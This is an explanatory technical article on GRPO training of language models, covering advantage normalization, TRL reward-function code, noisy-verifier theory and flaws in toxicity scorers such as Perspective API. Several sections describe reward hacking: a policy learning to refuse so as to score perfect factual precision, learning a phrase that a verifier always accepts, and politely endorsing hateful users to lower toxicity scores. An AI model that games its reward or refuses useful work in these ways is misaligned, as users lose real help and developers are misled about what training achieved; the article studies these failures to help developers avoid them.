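# Choosing the reward in GRPO training: toxicity, factuality, mathematical correctness and chain-of-thought quality

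## How GRPO turns a score into a change in behaviour

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is a reinforcement learning algorithm for language models. It starts from a model that already writes fluent text, samples several answers to each prompt, scores them, and adjusts the model's weights to make higher-scoring answers more likely and lower-scoring ones less likely. The scores come from a reward function, which is a program or a second model that the developer can replace without changing the rest of the code. Developers can therefore use the same code to train for inoffensive language, true statements, correct mathematics or orderly reasoning. Each aim has its own reward functions, but none measures its aim completely, and the omissions affect the trained model as much as what the functions do measure.

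### Reinforcement learning on a language model

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each position, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software draws one at random according to those probabilities. The same prompt can therefore lead to many different answers, and the probability of each complete answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities. Ordinary supervised training raises the probability of existing texts, while reinforcement learning uses texts that the model produces during training. Researchers call the model being trained the policy and each answer it samples a completion. A completion includes any chain of thought, which is the reasoning that the model writes before its final answer.

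The reward function gives each completion a score, but the score alone is a poor guide to how the weights should change. A reward of 0.7 is high for a prompt on which the policy usually gets 0.2, but low for one on which it usually gets 0.9. Algorithms therefore subtract a baseline, an estimate of the policy's usual reward on that prompt, and use the difference, called the advantage. In *Lecture 4* of an online course on the subject, Lambert gives the simplest form of the rule, that a positive advantage increases a completion's probability and a negative one decreases it.

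Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the algorithm from which GRPO descends, trains a second network, the value model, to predict the baseline at every token. This network is typically about as large as the policy. By Lambert's count, PPO on a 7-billion-parameter model keeps four networks of about 14 GB each in memory: the policy, the value model, a reward model and a frozen copy of the original policy.

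*DeepSeekMath* (Shao, Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) introduced GRPO, which replaces the value model with a simpler baseline, the average reward of several completions for the same prompt. The change was meant to save memory and to avoid a training problem. The reward usually arrives only at the last token, which makes it hard to train a value model that predicts accurately at every earlier token. After GRPO training on about 144,000 questions, the paper's model rose from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a collection of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a collection of competition problems.

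### The algorithm step by step

A round of GRPO begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt, the policy samples a group of *G* completions. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64. The default in TRL, an open-source training library, is eight, according to Hugging Face's *GRPO Trainer* documentation.

The reward function then scores every completion in the group, which yields the numbers $r_1, \dots, r_G$. GRPO turns them into advantages by subtracting the group's mean, $\mu$, and dividing by the group's standard deviation, $\sigma$:

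$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

An advantage of +1 means that a completion scored one standard deviation above its group's average, whatever the reward's units. Completions for other prompts don't affect the comparison. If every completion in a group gets the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy.

In the usual form of GRPO, every token in a completion receives the same advantage, calculated for the completion as a whole. Training therefore makes a correct multiplication and a rude remark that follows it more likely or less likely together. *DeepSeekMath* also describes a variant that uses a process reward model, which scores individual reasoning steps instead of the final answer. In this variant, a token's advantage is the sum of the normalized rewards for all the steps that end at or after it, so different parts of one completion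 can receive different advantages.

The advantages then enter the objective that the training step maximizes. Each token of completion *i* contributes the quantity

$$\min(\rho A_i,\ \bar{\rho} A_i) - \beta K$$

and the original algorithm averages it over the tokens of each completion and then over the group. The ratio $\rho$ compares two probabilities for the token: the one the policy assigns now, divided by the one it assigned at the time of sampling. The clipped ratio $\bar{\rho}$ is the same number, except that it cannot leave the range from $1-\varepsilon$ to $1+\varepsilon$. *K* measures how far the policy has drifted from a reference model at that token, and β sets the weight of that term. Where the advantage is positive, the objective grows as the ratio grows, so the update makes those tokens more likely. Where the advantage is negative, the update makes them less likely.

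Clipping is one of two devices that limit how far the policy can move. It removes the incentive to push a token's probability further once the ratio of its new probability to its old one leaves a narrow band around 1. With ε at 0.2 and a starting probability of 0.30, the objective stops improving above 0.36 if the token's advantage is positive, and below 0.24 if it is negative. Clipping has an effect only when the trainer takes several update steps on the same completions. With a single update per batch, as in *DeepSeekMath* and in TRL's default settings, the ratio is exactly 1 when the update is computed.

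The KL penalty (named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two probability distributions) discourages the policy from drifting away from a reference model over the whole run. The reference model is usually a copy of the policy from before reinforcement learning began. The penalty for each token is estimated as $x - \log x - 1$, where *x* is the reference model's probability for the token divided by the policy's. This is zero where the two probabilities are equal, about 0.19 where the policy has doubled the token's probability and about 0.31 where it has halved it. PPO implementations usually subtract the penalty from the reward. GRPO keeps it as a separate term, so the advantages depend only on how the rewards compare.

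The coefficient β sets the strength of the KL penalty, and the values used in practice have fallen considerably. *DeepSeekMath* used 0.04. Training for DeepSeek-R1, a well-known reasoning model, used 0.001, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*. TRL now defaults to zero, which Hugging Face justifies by citing several studies that found the penalty inessential. A run with the default settings does not load a reference model, and only the reward determines which way the policy moves. Any flaw in the reward is therefore less constrained than it would have been in 2024.

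### Learned rewards and checked answers

The original GRPO experiments used rewards from a learned reward model, although many people now associate GRPO with automatic checking of mathematical answers. *DeepSeekMath* presents the group comparison as a natural fit for reward models because they typically learn from comparisons between answers to the same question.

*Tülu 3* (2024), a report by Lambert and colleagues on how to train open models after their initial pretraining, gave the practice of rewarding a direct check the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. RLVR replaces the reward model with a verifier, a function that checks whether an answer is correct. The Tülu verifier gave a reward of 10 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. Training used PPO and roughly 30,000 prompts from GSM8K, MATH, and a set of instructions with constraints that a program can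 test. The 8-billion-parameter model improved from 84.3% to 87.6% on GSM8K and from 42.0% to 43.7% on MATH. Under GRPO, the choice of 10 would hardly have mattered, because dividing by the standard deviation gives the same advantages for a reward of 10 as for a reward of 1.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of verifier errors, credits DeepSeek-R1 with popularizing the combination of verifiable rewards and GRPO. The reward and the algorithm are still separate choices. Lambert points out in another lecture of the same course that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) and the older reinforcement learning from human feedback use the same algorithms and differ in the source of the reward.

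### The reward function as a plug-in

This independence is visible in code that uses TRL. The library reached version 1.0 on 31 March 2026 and, according to Hugging Face's *TRL v1.0* (2026) announcement, includes more than 75 training methods. To run GRPO, a user supplies a model, a dataset of prompts and at least one reward function. The sketch below assumes plain-text prompts, and `final_number` and `toxicity` are helper functions the user would write.

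```python
from trl import GRPOConfig, GRPOTrainer

def math_reward(completions, answer, **kwargs):
    return [1.0 if final_number(c) == a else 0.0
            for c, a in zip(completions, answer)]

def nontoxic_reward(completions, **kwargs):
    return [1.0 - toxicity(c) for c in completions]

trainer = GRPOTrainer(
    model="Qwen/Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct",
    args=GRPOConfig(num_generations=4),
    reward_funcs=math_reward,      # or nontoxic_reward
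    train_dataset=dataset,         # columns: "prompt", "answer"
)
trainer.train()
```

After each round of sampling, the trainer calls the reward function with the prompts, the completions and every additional column of the dataset. The dataset above has a column named `answer`, so the function can receive the answer key through an argument of the same name. A factuality reward could receive reference documents in the same way. The function returns a list with one number per completion.

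The trainer does not restrict what the score measures. The first custom reward in Hugging Face's documentation returns the completion's length in tokens, so a policy trained on it would learn to write longer completions. The reward function can be ordinary Python code. It can also call a remote service and wait for the reply, which suits an LLM judge (a language model prompted to grade another model's output).

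A third option is to name a classifier and let the trainer load it. In Hugging Face's *grpo_trainer.py*, the trainer joins the prompt and completion into one text, runs the classifier on it, and uses the single number it outputs as the reward. If a toxicity classifier's output rises with toxicity, the run will train the policy to be toxic unless the user writes a wrapper that reverses the scale, as `nontoxic_reward` does. Because the classifier also processes the prompt, an offensive question can affect the score of a courteous reply.

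A user can pass several reward functions. The trainer then adds their rewards, each with a weight of 1 unless the user sets `reward_weights`, and computes the advantages from the total.

A reward function may also return `None` for a completion it does not apply to. The documentation gives the example of a dataset that mixes mathematics and programming, where the mathematics function returns `None` on every programming prompt. All the completions in a group then skip the same function, so the comparison among them stays fair. The comparison is not fair when one completion in a group gets `None` and the others get numbers. Hugging Face's code leaves the `None` out of the sum. If no other reward function applies, the completion gets a reward of 0, and the trainer logs a warning and continues training.

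### One prompt, four answers, four rewards

An invented example shows how much depends on the choice of function. The prompt asks how many minutes there are in 2.5 days. The correct answer is 3,600, since 2.5 days are 60 hours and each hour has 60 minutes. The policy samples a group of four completions:

- **A:** "2.5 days are 60 hours, and 60 times 60 is 3,600, you idiot." The answer is correct and the reasoning sound, but the tone is insulting.
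- **B:** "Happy to help! A day has 24 hours, so 2.5 days have 60 hours. An hour has 60 minutes, so the total is 3,000." The argument is polite and neat, and the last multiplication is wrong.
- **C:** "Gladly! A week has seven days, a day has 20 hours and an hour has 100 minutes, so the answer is 3,600." The answer is correct and polite, but two of its four claims are false and the conclusion does not follow from them.
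- **D:** "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." This is a polite refusal.

The table shows each completion's reward and, after the arrow, its advantage. The last two columns differ only in the score given to a refusal.

| | Correct answer | Non-toxicity | Reasoning grade | Factual precision (refusal = 1) | Factual precision (refusal = 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 → +1.00 | 0.20 → −1.73 | 0.9 → +1.36 | 1 → +0.90 | 1 → +1.18 |
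| B | 0 → −1.00 | 0.98 → +0.58 | 0.6 → +0.54 | 0.75 → −0.30 | 0.75 → +0.51 |
| C | 1 → +1.00 | 0.98 → +0.58 | 0.1 → −0.82 | 0.5 → −1.51 | 0.5 → −0.17 |
| D | 0 → −1.00 | 0.98 → +0.58 | 0 → −1.09 | 1 → +0.90 | 0 → −1.52 |

These figures use the population standard deviation, which divides by the number of completions, as in Lambert's version of the formula. TRL divides by one less than that number, which makes every advantage in a group of four about 13% smaller without changing its sign.

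The mathematics reward reinforces A and C equally. It makes A's insult more likely along with its arithmetic, and it also makes C's false statements more likely. B, which has an error in its last step, scores no higher than D, which does not attempt the problem.

Under the non-toxicity reward, the only completion with both a correct answer and sound reasoning becomes less likely. The other three, including the refusal, are reinforced equally. The size of the penalty also depends little on how toxic the completion is. If A had been merely curt and scored 0.90 instead of 0.20, its advantage would still have been −1.73, because dividing by the standard deviation always gives that value to a single low score in a group of four when the other three scores are equal.

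With the reasoning grade as the reward, GRPO reinforces B, whose answer is wrong, because most of its steps are sound, and suppresses C, whose answer is right. A developer might accept this if they care more about presentable working than correct answers.

Factual precision is the share of a text's atomic claims, meaning single statements that can be checked separately, that the evidence supports. A refusal contains no claims, so its precision is zero divided by zero. Whoever writes the reward function has to pick a value, and that choice determines whether the policy learns to answer or to decline. If the function returns 1 because the refusal contains nothing false, then D, the refusal, receives the same advantage as A. If it returns 0, D becomes the worst completion in the group, and the lower average raises the advantage of the incorrect answer B from −0.30 to +0.51. Returning `None`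 has the same effect as 0 in TRL's default mode when there is no other reward function. In an alternative mode, which normalizes each function's rewards before adding them up, returning `None` would make the refusal's advantage close to neutral.

### False positives, false negatives and reward hacking

A false positive is a bad completion that the scorer rewards, and what counts as bad depends on the developer's aim. Under the mathematics reward, C is a false positive if the developer wants valid reasoning, but a success if they want only the right number. Gupta and Joshi make the same point about correct answers that rest on flawed steps. Under the reasoning grade, B is a false positive if the developer uses that grade as a proxy for correct solutions.

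A false negative is a good completion that the scorer rejects. Answer checkers often produce them because of trivial formatting differences. Hugging Face's sample accuracy reward compares two strings character by character, so a completion that gives "3,600" fails if the answer key has "3600". Suppose A included the comma and C left it out. The rewards become 0, 0, 1, 0, and the advantages −0.58 for A, B and D and +1.73 for C. The checker made only one mistake, about A, but training now makes A's sound solution less likely, and the advantage of C's nonsensical solution has grown by almost three quarters. Since GRPO scores completions against each other, an error in one reward changes the advantages of the whole group.

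Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without improving what the reward was meant to measure. Factual precision is open to this when refusals score 1. On an easy question such as this one, a fully accurate answer can match the refusal's score. On a hard question, where every attempt contains some mistake, the refusal scores highest, and each such group makes refusing a little more likely. The policy can end up with perfect factual precision while telling the user nothing. This requires no intention to cheat, since the update only raises the probability of completions that scored above their group's average. Gupta and Joshi note that GRPO amplifies whatever the verifier accepts, including false positives. It can do this only with completions that the policy samples. If the policy had never refused a question about minutes and days, the reward would have had the same flaw, but training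 would not have reinforced refusals there.

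## What the mathematics says about any reward

Some consequences of GRPO's update rule hold for every reward function. Most of them follow from the formula for the advantage, $A_i = (r_i - \mu)/\sigma$, and a developer can work them out before training.

### Only order and relative spacing count

Suppose a developer replaces every reward $r$ with $ar + b$, where $a$ is positive. The group's mean becomes $a\mu + b$ and its standard deviation becomes $a\sigma$, so the new advantages are

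$$\frac{(ar_i + b) - (a\mu + b)}{a\sigma} = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}$$

When correctness is the only reward, scoring right answers 1 and wrong answers 0 gives the same advantages as scoring them 1 and −1. A harsher penalty for wrong answers makes no difference as long as only two scores are possible.

With three or more possible scores, the spacing between them affects the advantages. If a correct answer scores 1, a refusal 0.5 and a wrong answer 0, a group with one of each has advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. Lowering the refusal's score to 0.1 changes these to +1.41, −0.59 and −0.82, so training now discourages refusing, though less strongly than answering wrongly.

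Normalization also stretches small differences, so a difference in the third decimal place of a classifier's scores can produce a full-sized update. Four completions with non-toxicity scores of 0.987, 0.988, 0.989 and 0.990 get advantages of about −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, the same as if their scores had been spread evenly from 0 to 1. Implementations usually add a small constant to the standard deviation, but this helps only when the spread is about as small as the constant.

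### Tied groups

With a 0/1 reward, a success rate of $p$ and a group of $G$ independent completions, the probability that all the rewards are equal, so that the group gives no signal, is

$$p^G + (1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight completions in a group get the same pass-or-fail reward is under 1% when the policy succeeds half the time and 66% when it succeeds 95% of the time. Larger groups tie less often, and with 64 completions the second figure falls to about 4%. Rare faults are the hardest to train away. If one completion in a hundred is toxic and the scorer returns only "toxic" or "not toxic", 92% of groups of eight give no signal, and so do 53% of groups of 64. Some training methods, such as DAPO, discard tied groups, but the prompts in those groups still give no signal.

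A graded reward can give different scores to completions that all miss the final answer. *SCOPE-RL* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) breaks hard mathematics problems into a chain of sub-questions and rewards each correct sub-answer, provided that all the earlier ones are correct. Eight completions that all fail can then still earn different rewards, depending on how many sub-questions each answered correctly before its first mistake.

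But a graded reward also breaks ties that a developer might want to keep. When all eight solutions in a group are correct, a 0/1 reward gives them the same score, and the update doesn't favor or penalize any of them. If a grader scores them between 0.91 and 0.93 instead, the update makes some of them less likely, and normalization makes these small differences count as much as large ones, even if they are noise. Grading helps when the intermediate scores carry information about the goal, as scores for correct sub-answers plausibly do.

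### Training amplifies whatever the scorer accepts

For a 0/1 reward with success rate $p$, a large group's rewards have a mean close to $p$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$ close to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. An accepted completion therefore has an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and a rejected one $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. At a success rate of 10%, these are +3.00 and −0.33. At 90%, they are +0.33 and −3.00. The two advantages always differ by $1/\sigma$.

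Mroueh (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, used this to work out where training leads when there is a KL penalty of strength β. The policy that best trades off advantage against the penalty multiplies each completion's probability under the reference model by $e^{A/\beta}$ and then rescales the results so that they sum to 1. Apart from a small constant that Mroueh adds for stability, the odds of success become

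$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{1-p_{\text{new}}} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}}{1-p_{\text{ref}}} \times e^{1/(\beta\sigma)}$$

where σ comes from the previous round's policy. The last factor is always greater than 1, so the success rate after each round exceeds the reference model's. With a reference success rate of 20% and β at 1 (far higher than in practice, to keep the numbers readable), repeating the calculation leads to a success rate of 68%. A prompt on which the reference model never succeeds stays at zero.

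The proof ignores clipping and assumes that each round finds the best possible policy, which real training does not do. Mroueh trained a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K, with β at 0.1, and its average success rate rose from 21% to 37.5%. Under the formula, the success rate would be close to 100% on practically every question the model can ever answer. The experiment supports the predicted direction of the change but not its size. On questions where the success rate started at zero, it barely changed, as the theory implies.

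In the proof, "success" means a reward of 1, whether or not the answer is correct, and every accepted completion gets the same multiplier. Suppose the 20% in the example consists of 15% correct answers and 5% wrong answers that the scorer always accepts. When the success rate reaches 68%, the policy gives correct answers about 51% of the time and the accepted wrong ones about 17%, so accuracy and the rate of false positives have both more than tripled.

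Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, group completions by the method they use to solve a problem. They find that without a KL penalty, the most common accepted method grows fastest and eventually displaces the rest. The same calculation predicts that a wrong method will displace the correct ones if the scorer always accepts it and it is the most common method at the start.

### Easy prompts, hard prompts and Dr. GRPO

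The division by σ also affects how much each prompt contributes to training. The average push on the policy's log-odds of success is $p(1-p)$ times the gap between the two advantages. In GRPO the gap is $1/\sigma$, so the push is $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. Without the division, the gap would be 1 and the push $p(1-p)$. In GRPO, a prompt with a 5% or 95% success rate gets 44% of the push that a prompt at 50% gets, compared with 19% without the division.

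*Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) calls this a difficulty bias. Extra weight for hard prompts may be welcome, because rare successes then count for more. But the division gives the same extra weight to prompts that the policy has almost mastered, where a rejection may well be a scoring error.

Dr. GRPO (the "Dr." stands for "done right"), a variant that Zichen Liu and colleagues introduced in *Understanding R1-Zero-like Training* (2025), subtracts the group's mean reward but does not divide by the standard deviation. It also drops the division by completion length. In the original objective, that division gives each token of a wrong 1,000-token answer a tenth of the penalty it would get in a wrong 100-token answer.

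Under Dr. GRPO, adding a constant to every reward still has no effect, but the scale matters again. A reward of 10 for correct answers, as in *Tülu 3*, makes the reward's contribution to the gradient ten times as large relative to the KL penalty as a reward of 1 would. Small differences in reward also give small advantages, which would be at most 0.0015 for the four non-toxicity scores above.

### What random scorer errors do

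Assume that a scorer makes mistakes at random, with one error rate for wrong completions and another for correct ones. A correct completion then earns on average 1 minus the false negative rate, and a wrong one earns the false positive rate. The difference between them is

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}$$

A perfect scorer has a *J* of 1, a coin toss has a *J* of 0, and a scorer that rewards wrong answers more often than right ones has a negative *J*. Subtracting the group's mean removes any reward that correct and incorrect completions both receive, so the useful signal is multiplied by *J*. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the scorer's errors have no other effect in Dr. GRPO. In GRPO, the errors also change the standard deviation, so the signal is multiplied by $J\sigma/\tilde{\sigma}$ instead, where $\tilde{\sigma}$ is the standard deviation of the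 noisy rewards.

The table uses a false positive rate of 10% and a false negative rate of 20%, so *J* is 0.7. It compares the average advantages of correct and wrong completions in large groups.

| Success rate | Gap, perfect scorer | Gap, noisy scorer | Signal left in GRPO | Signal left in Dr. GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% | 70% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% | 70% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% | 70% |

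GRPO loses the most signal on very hard and very easy prompts, which it also weights more heavily. Suppose a scorer accepts 80% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones. On a hard prompt where only 5% of completions are correct, it accepts 13.5% of completions, and 70% of those are wrong. The average update still favours correct answers, because the scorer accepts a larger share of them than of wrong ones.

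Random errors also break ties. If all eight completions are wrong, a 10% false positive rate makes at least one look correct in 57% of groups. A prompt that would have produced no policy update now pushes the policy in an arbitrary direction. These pushes cancel out on average, but they make training noisier.

Rad and colleagues turn the average update into an equation for how the success rate changes over time. It is a mean-field analysis, which means that it follows the average change and ignores the randomness of individual samples. In its simplest form, with learning rate η and no KL penalty, the equation is

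$$\frac{dp}{dt} = \eta\, \frac{J}{\tilde{\sigma}}\, p^2(1-p)^2$$

Everything on the right except *J* is positive, so the sign of *J* determines which way the success rate moves. If *J* is positive, the success rate climbs toward 100%, however noisy the scorer is. If *J* is negative, the success rate falls toward zero, and if *J* is zero, it drifts. The paper describes the positive case as "rate, not fate" because errors slow learning but do not change where it ends.

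To test this, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B on 10,239 Python problems and flipped the unit test results at chosen rates. They ran each setting five times for 1,410 steps, with groups of eight and no KL penalty. The untrained model solved about 12.8% of the validation problems on the first attempt.

| *J* | False positive rate | False negative rate | Solved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
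| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% |

The change of direction at zero is clear. The claim about the end point remains untested because training stopped after two passes through the data, when the noisier runs were still behind. The collapse at −0.1 may have a second cause. Rad and colleagues note that failing policies can write answers that exceed the length limit, and that these answers automatically score zero, which adds false negatives.

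At the same *J* of 0.3, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Rad and colleagues link this to how fast errors disappear late in training, but their equation predicts the opposite, with faster late progress when there are no false negatives. Conditions early in training explain the result better. At a success rate of 13%, the noisy rewards have a standard deviation of about 0.44 with only false positives and 0.19 with only false negatives. The equation divides by this standard deviation, so it predicts initial progress about 2.3 times as fast with only false negatives. Frequent ties in groups of eight would remove much of that lead, but not all of it.

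A KL penalty changes where training ends as well as its speed. The policy settles where the push from the reward balances the pull toward the reference model, so a weaker push leaves it closer to the reference. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that random errors then lead to a strictly lower success rate, and the equations of Rad and colleagues give the same result when they include the penalty. In the earlier example, with a reference success rate of 20% and β at 1, a perfect scorer led to a success rate of 68%. A scorer with the error rates in the first table leads to about 50%, and longer training does not close the gap.

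### Correcting for known error rates

Standard GRPO cancels the obvious correction for a reward whose two error rates are known. That correction subtracts the false positive rate from each reward and divides the result by *J*, so that the corrected reward averages 1 for correct completions and 0 for wrong ones. This only shifts and rescales the rewards, and normalization removes both changes. To have any effect, a correction has to change the normalization or bypass it.

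For GRPO, El Mansouri and colleagues divide the corrected rewards by an estimate of the standard deviation that perfect rewards would have. For Dr. GRPO, they use the corrected rewards directly. If all prompts share the same pair of error rates, the Dr. GRPO version multiplies every advantage by $1/J$, which strengthens the reward relative to the KL penalty, much as a smaller β would.

El Mansouri and colleagues tested the Dr. GRPO version of their correction on GSM8K. With AceMath-7B-RM as the scorer, a reward model that rejected 39% of correct answers and accepted 2% of wrong ones, the correction raised the accuracy of Llama-3.2-1B from 52.5% to 59.2%. In a run with artificial errors of 10% and 20%, the corrected model reached 71.0%, while the same model trained with a perfect scorer reached 65.7%. Removing noise cannot explain why the corrected model did better than the one trained without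 noise. The researchers suggest a regularizing effect, and the stronger weight on the reward is another possibility. On programming problems, where the reward model accepted 53% of wrong answers, the correction gained 1.5 points for one model and 0.1 for another.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a correction that needs only the false negative rate. It replaces the advantage of an accepted completion with that rate, and the advantage of a rejected one with the rate minus 1. With a false negative rate of 20%, these weights are +0.2 and −0.8, so a correct completion has an average weight of 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0. If the false positive rate is 10%, a wrong completion has an average weight of 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, which is −*J*. The method therefore works by making wrong completions less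 likely, and on average it moves the policy in the same direction as a perfect scorer would.

To estimate how often a rule-based checker rejected correct answers during training, Cai and colleagues had a small language model recheck a sample of the rejected answers. Correcting the rewards for this error rate raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks by 1.4 to 2.4 points over uncorrected rule-based rewards, across four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

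All of this assumes that the chance of an error depends only on whether the completion is correct. Cai and colleagues broke that assumption in one experiment by setting the false negative rate to 5% for some answer formats and 45% for others, with a false positive rate of 20% throughout. *J* was at least 0.35 for every format, so the theory of random errors predicts slower improvement. But without a correction, average accuracy fell from 20.3% to 17.6%. With the correction it rose to 31.9%, so the method can tolerate some violations of its assumption. However, Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the method failed on answer keys that contained the model's own typical mistakes, even when given the true error rates.

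### Errors that the policy can learn to trigger

A policy can learn to cause scoring errors that depend on what it writes, but not random ones. Suppose a scorer accepts every correct completion and any completion containing a certain phrase. At first, 5% of wrong completions contain the phrase, so the false positive rate is 5% and *J* is 0.95. Based on these initial values, we would expect training to go almost as well as with a perfect scorer.

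However, a wrong completion with the phrase always earns a reward of 1, so it has the same advantage as a correct one. Training makes both more likely. As the phrase spreads, the false positive rate on the policy's current output rises, and *J* falls. If every completion contains the phrase, the scorer accepts them all, and all completions in a group get the same reward. The reward then no longer pushes the policy in any direction, including back toward correct answers.

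Measuring *J* before training cannot reveal this, because *J* averages over all wrong completions and hides the few that the verifier always accepts. The effect depends on how much reward the phrase brings and how often the policy produces it at the start. Gupta and Joshi cite a controlled experiment in which training with a verifier that accepted any answer containing "python" left the policy with 0.6% accuracy, compared with 85.6% with a clean verifier. They also call the lack of a theory of such errors under GRPO the largest open problem in the field.

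Skalse and colleagues (2022) showed that a proxy reward, one that stands in for the real goal, can be hacked unless it is equivalent to that goal. Gao and colleagues (2023) studied learned reward models and found that a policy eventually over-optimizes them, so that the proxy score keeps rising after quality under the intended reward has begun to fall. Neither result depends on GRPO. Scorers of toxicity, factuality and reasoning are all proxies, and so is an answer checker if the developer also cares about the steps leading to the answer.

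### Some credit for individual steps

*GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2026) proves that GRPO distinguishes between some steps even when a final-answer reward gives every token in a completion the same advantage. When several completions in a group begin with the same tokens, their contributions to the update at those tokens add up. The total is the same as if each shared token carried the average advantage of the completions that share it. An opening step therefore gets credit according to how often it led to a reward, as it would from a process reward model that estimated each step's value by sampling continuations.

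The proof assumes one update per batch and an objective that averages over all tokens in the group, rather than averaging within each completion first. In practice, some completions in a group almost always overlap. When Sullivan and Koller trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with groups of six, only 12 of 6,700 groups had no overlap. However, the shared part can be short. It grew as the policy improved and its answers became more alike.

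This hidden credit can work against the best completion. Suppose six completions receive rewards of 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 1, 0 and 0, and the last three share an opening. Those three average 0.33, below the group's 0.42, so training makes the opening less likely even though the best completion starts with it. The effect is also three times as large because three completions share the opening. Sullivan and Koller's variant, λ-GRPO, divides each token's contribution by the number of completions that share it. With no KL penalty, it raised the 1.5-billion-parameter model's average over five mathematics benchmarks from 51.8% to 55.8%, while standard GRPO lowered it to 48.4%. For a small Llama model trained with a KL penalty, λ-GRPO made almost no difference.

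GRPO credits a step only according to how often it precedes a reward, so it can reinforce a false step. In the earlier example, it will reinforce the false claim that an hour has 100 minutes if completions that open with that claim reach the right answer more often than the rest of their group.

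## What toxicity scorers measure: audits on fixed text

A toxicity reward usually comes from a classifier built to moderate online comments or to screen a chatbot's inputs and outputs. Researchers have audited these classifiers on texts that people had already labelled. None of these audits involved training a language model on the scores, so what a policy could gain from each error is inferred from how GRPO works.

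### From annotators' labels to a number

Developers build a toxicity scorer by asking annotators to mark the toxic comments in a large collection, then training a classifier to predict those marks. For a new text, the classifier outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of how likely the text is to be marked toxic.

Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched Perspective API, a free service, in 2017, and it made this kind of score a research standard. Jigsaw's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" language that is likely to make someone leave a discussion. Perspective also separately scores attributes such as insult, profanity, threat and identity attack.

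Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective. Of these, 61 used it to grade language models and 29 used it to filter their training data. The review traces some of Perspective's problems to its labels. Jigsaw's public definition of toxicity requires a comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but the instructions to annotators required only one of the two. The link between rudeness and driving people away is also doubtful, since people spent less time on their social media feeds when an experiment removed toxic posts.

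### Benchmarks, silent retraining and closure

Much of what researchers know about toxic language models rests on Perspective scores. RealToxicityPrompts, a 2020 dataset, contains about 100,000 sentences from the web, with about 25,000 from each quarter of Perspective's scale. It splits each sentence into a prompt and a continuation. In the standard test, a model continues each prompt 25 times and Perspective scores the results. One measure is the highest of the 25 scores, averaged over prompts, and another is the share of prompts with at least one continuation scoring above 0.5. HELM, a benchmark suite from Stanford, uses 1,000 of the prompts with five continuations each.

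Jigsaw periodically retrained the model behind the service, often without announcing it. Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues (2023) rescored RealToxicityPrompts with the service in February 2023 for *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*. The number of toxic prompts had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. The paper reports this as a 49% drop, and the review repeats that figure, but the counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had changed from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had changed from non-toxic to toxic. Rescoring the same stored outputs from HELM moved one OpenAI model from 35th to 23rd place out of 37.

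Retraining the scorer during a GRPO run would change the reward without warning. Measured toxicity could then fall because of the new scorer, and the developer might mistake this for an improvement in the policy.

Perspective will close on 31 December 2026, and Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* offers no direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to rescore old outputs or compare a new model with them on equal terms. Hartmann and colleagues have archived Perspective's scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which can still be used for comparison. But the archive won't include scores for the new completions a policy generates during training, so nobody will be able to repeat a training run that used Perspective as its reward.

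### What the score leaves out

Perspective scores a text without the conversation around it, so "Yes, I completely agree with you" gets the same score whether it answers a cooking tip or a racist rant. A policy trained to lower that score could therefore earn a high reward by politely endorsing whatever a hateful user writes.

While scoring song lyrics for *Hacker's Paradise*, Talas and Hutchings found that Perspective accepted requests of up to 20 kB but processed only the first 501 characters. That is roughly 85 English words, which a chain of thought can easily fill before the answer begins. Insults after that point would not lower the reward, so training would not remove them. If the developer's code puts the prompt in front of the completion, a long prompt can fill the whole window. Every completion in the group then gets the same score, so the group provides no training signal.

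The score is also hard to interpret. According to the review, Jigsaw normalized the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half not, unlike any real stream of text. A score of 0.8 does not mean that 80% of readers would object, or that the text is twice as bad as one at 0.4. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives*, only half of the participants agreed when Perspective rated content 90% likely to be toxic. GRPO's advantages depend on the spacing between scores, so a reward of 1 minus toxicity treats that spacing as a measure of how much more toxic one text is than another, which it is not.

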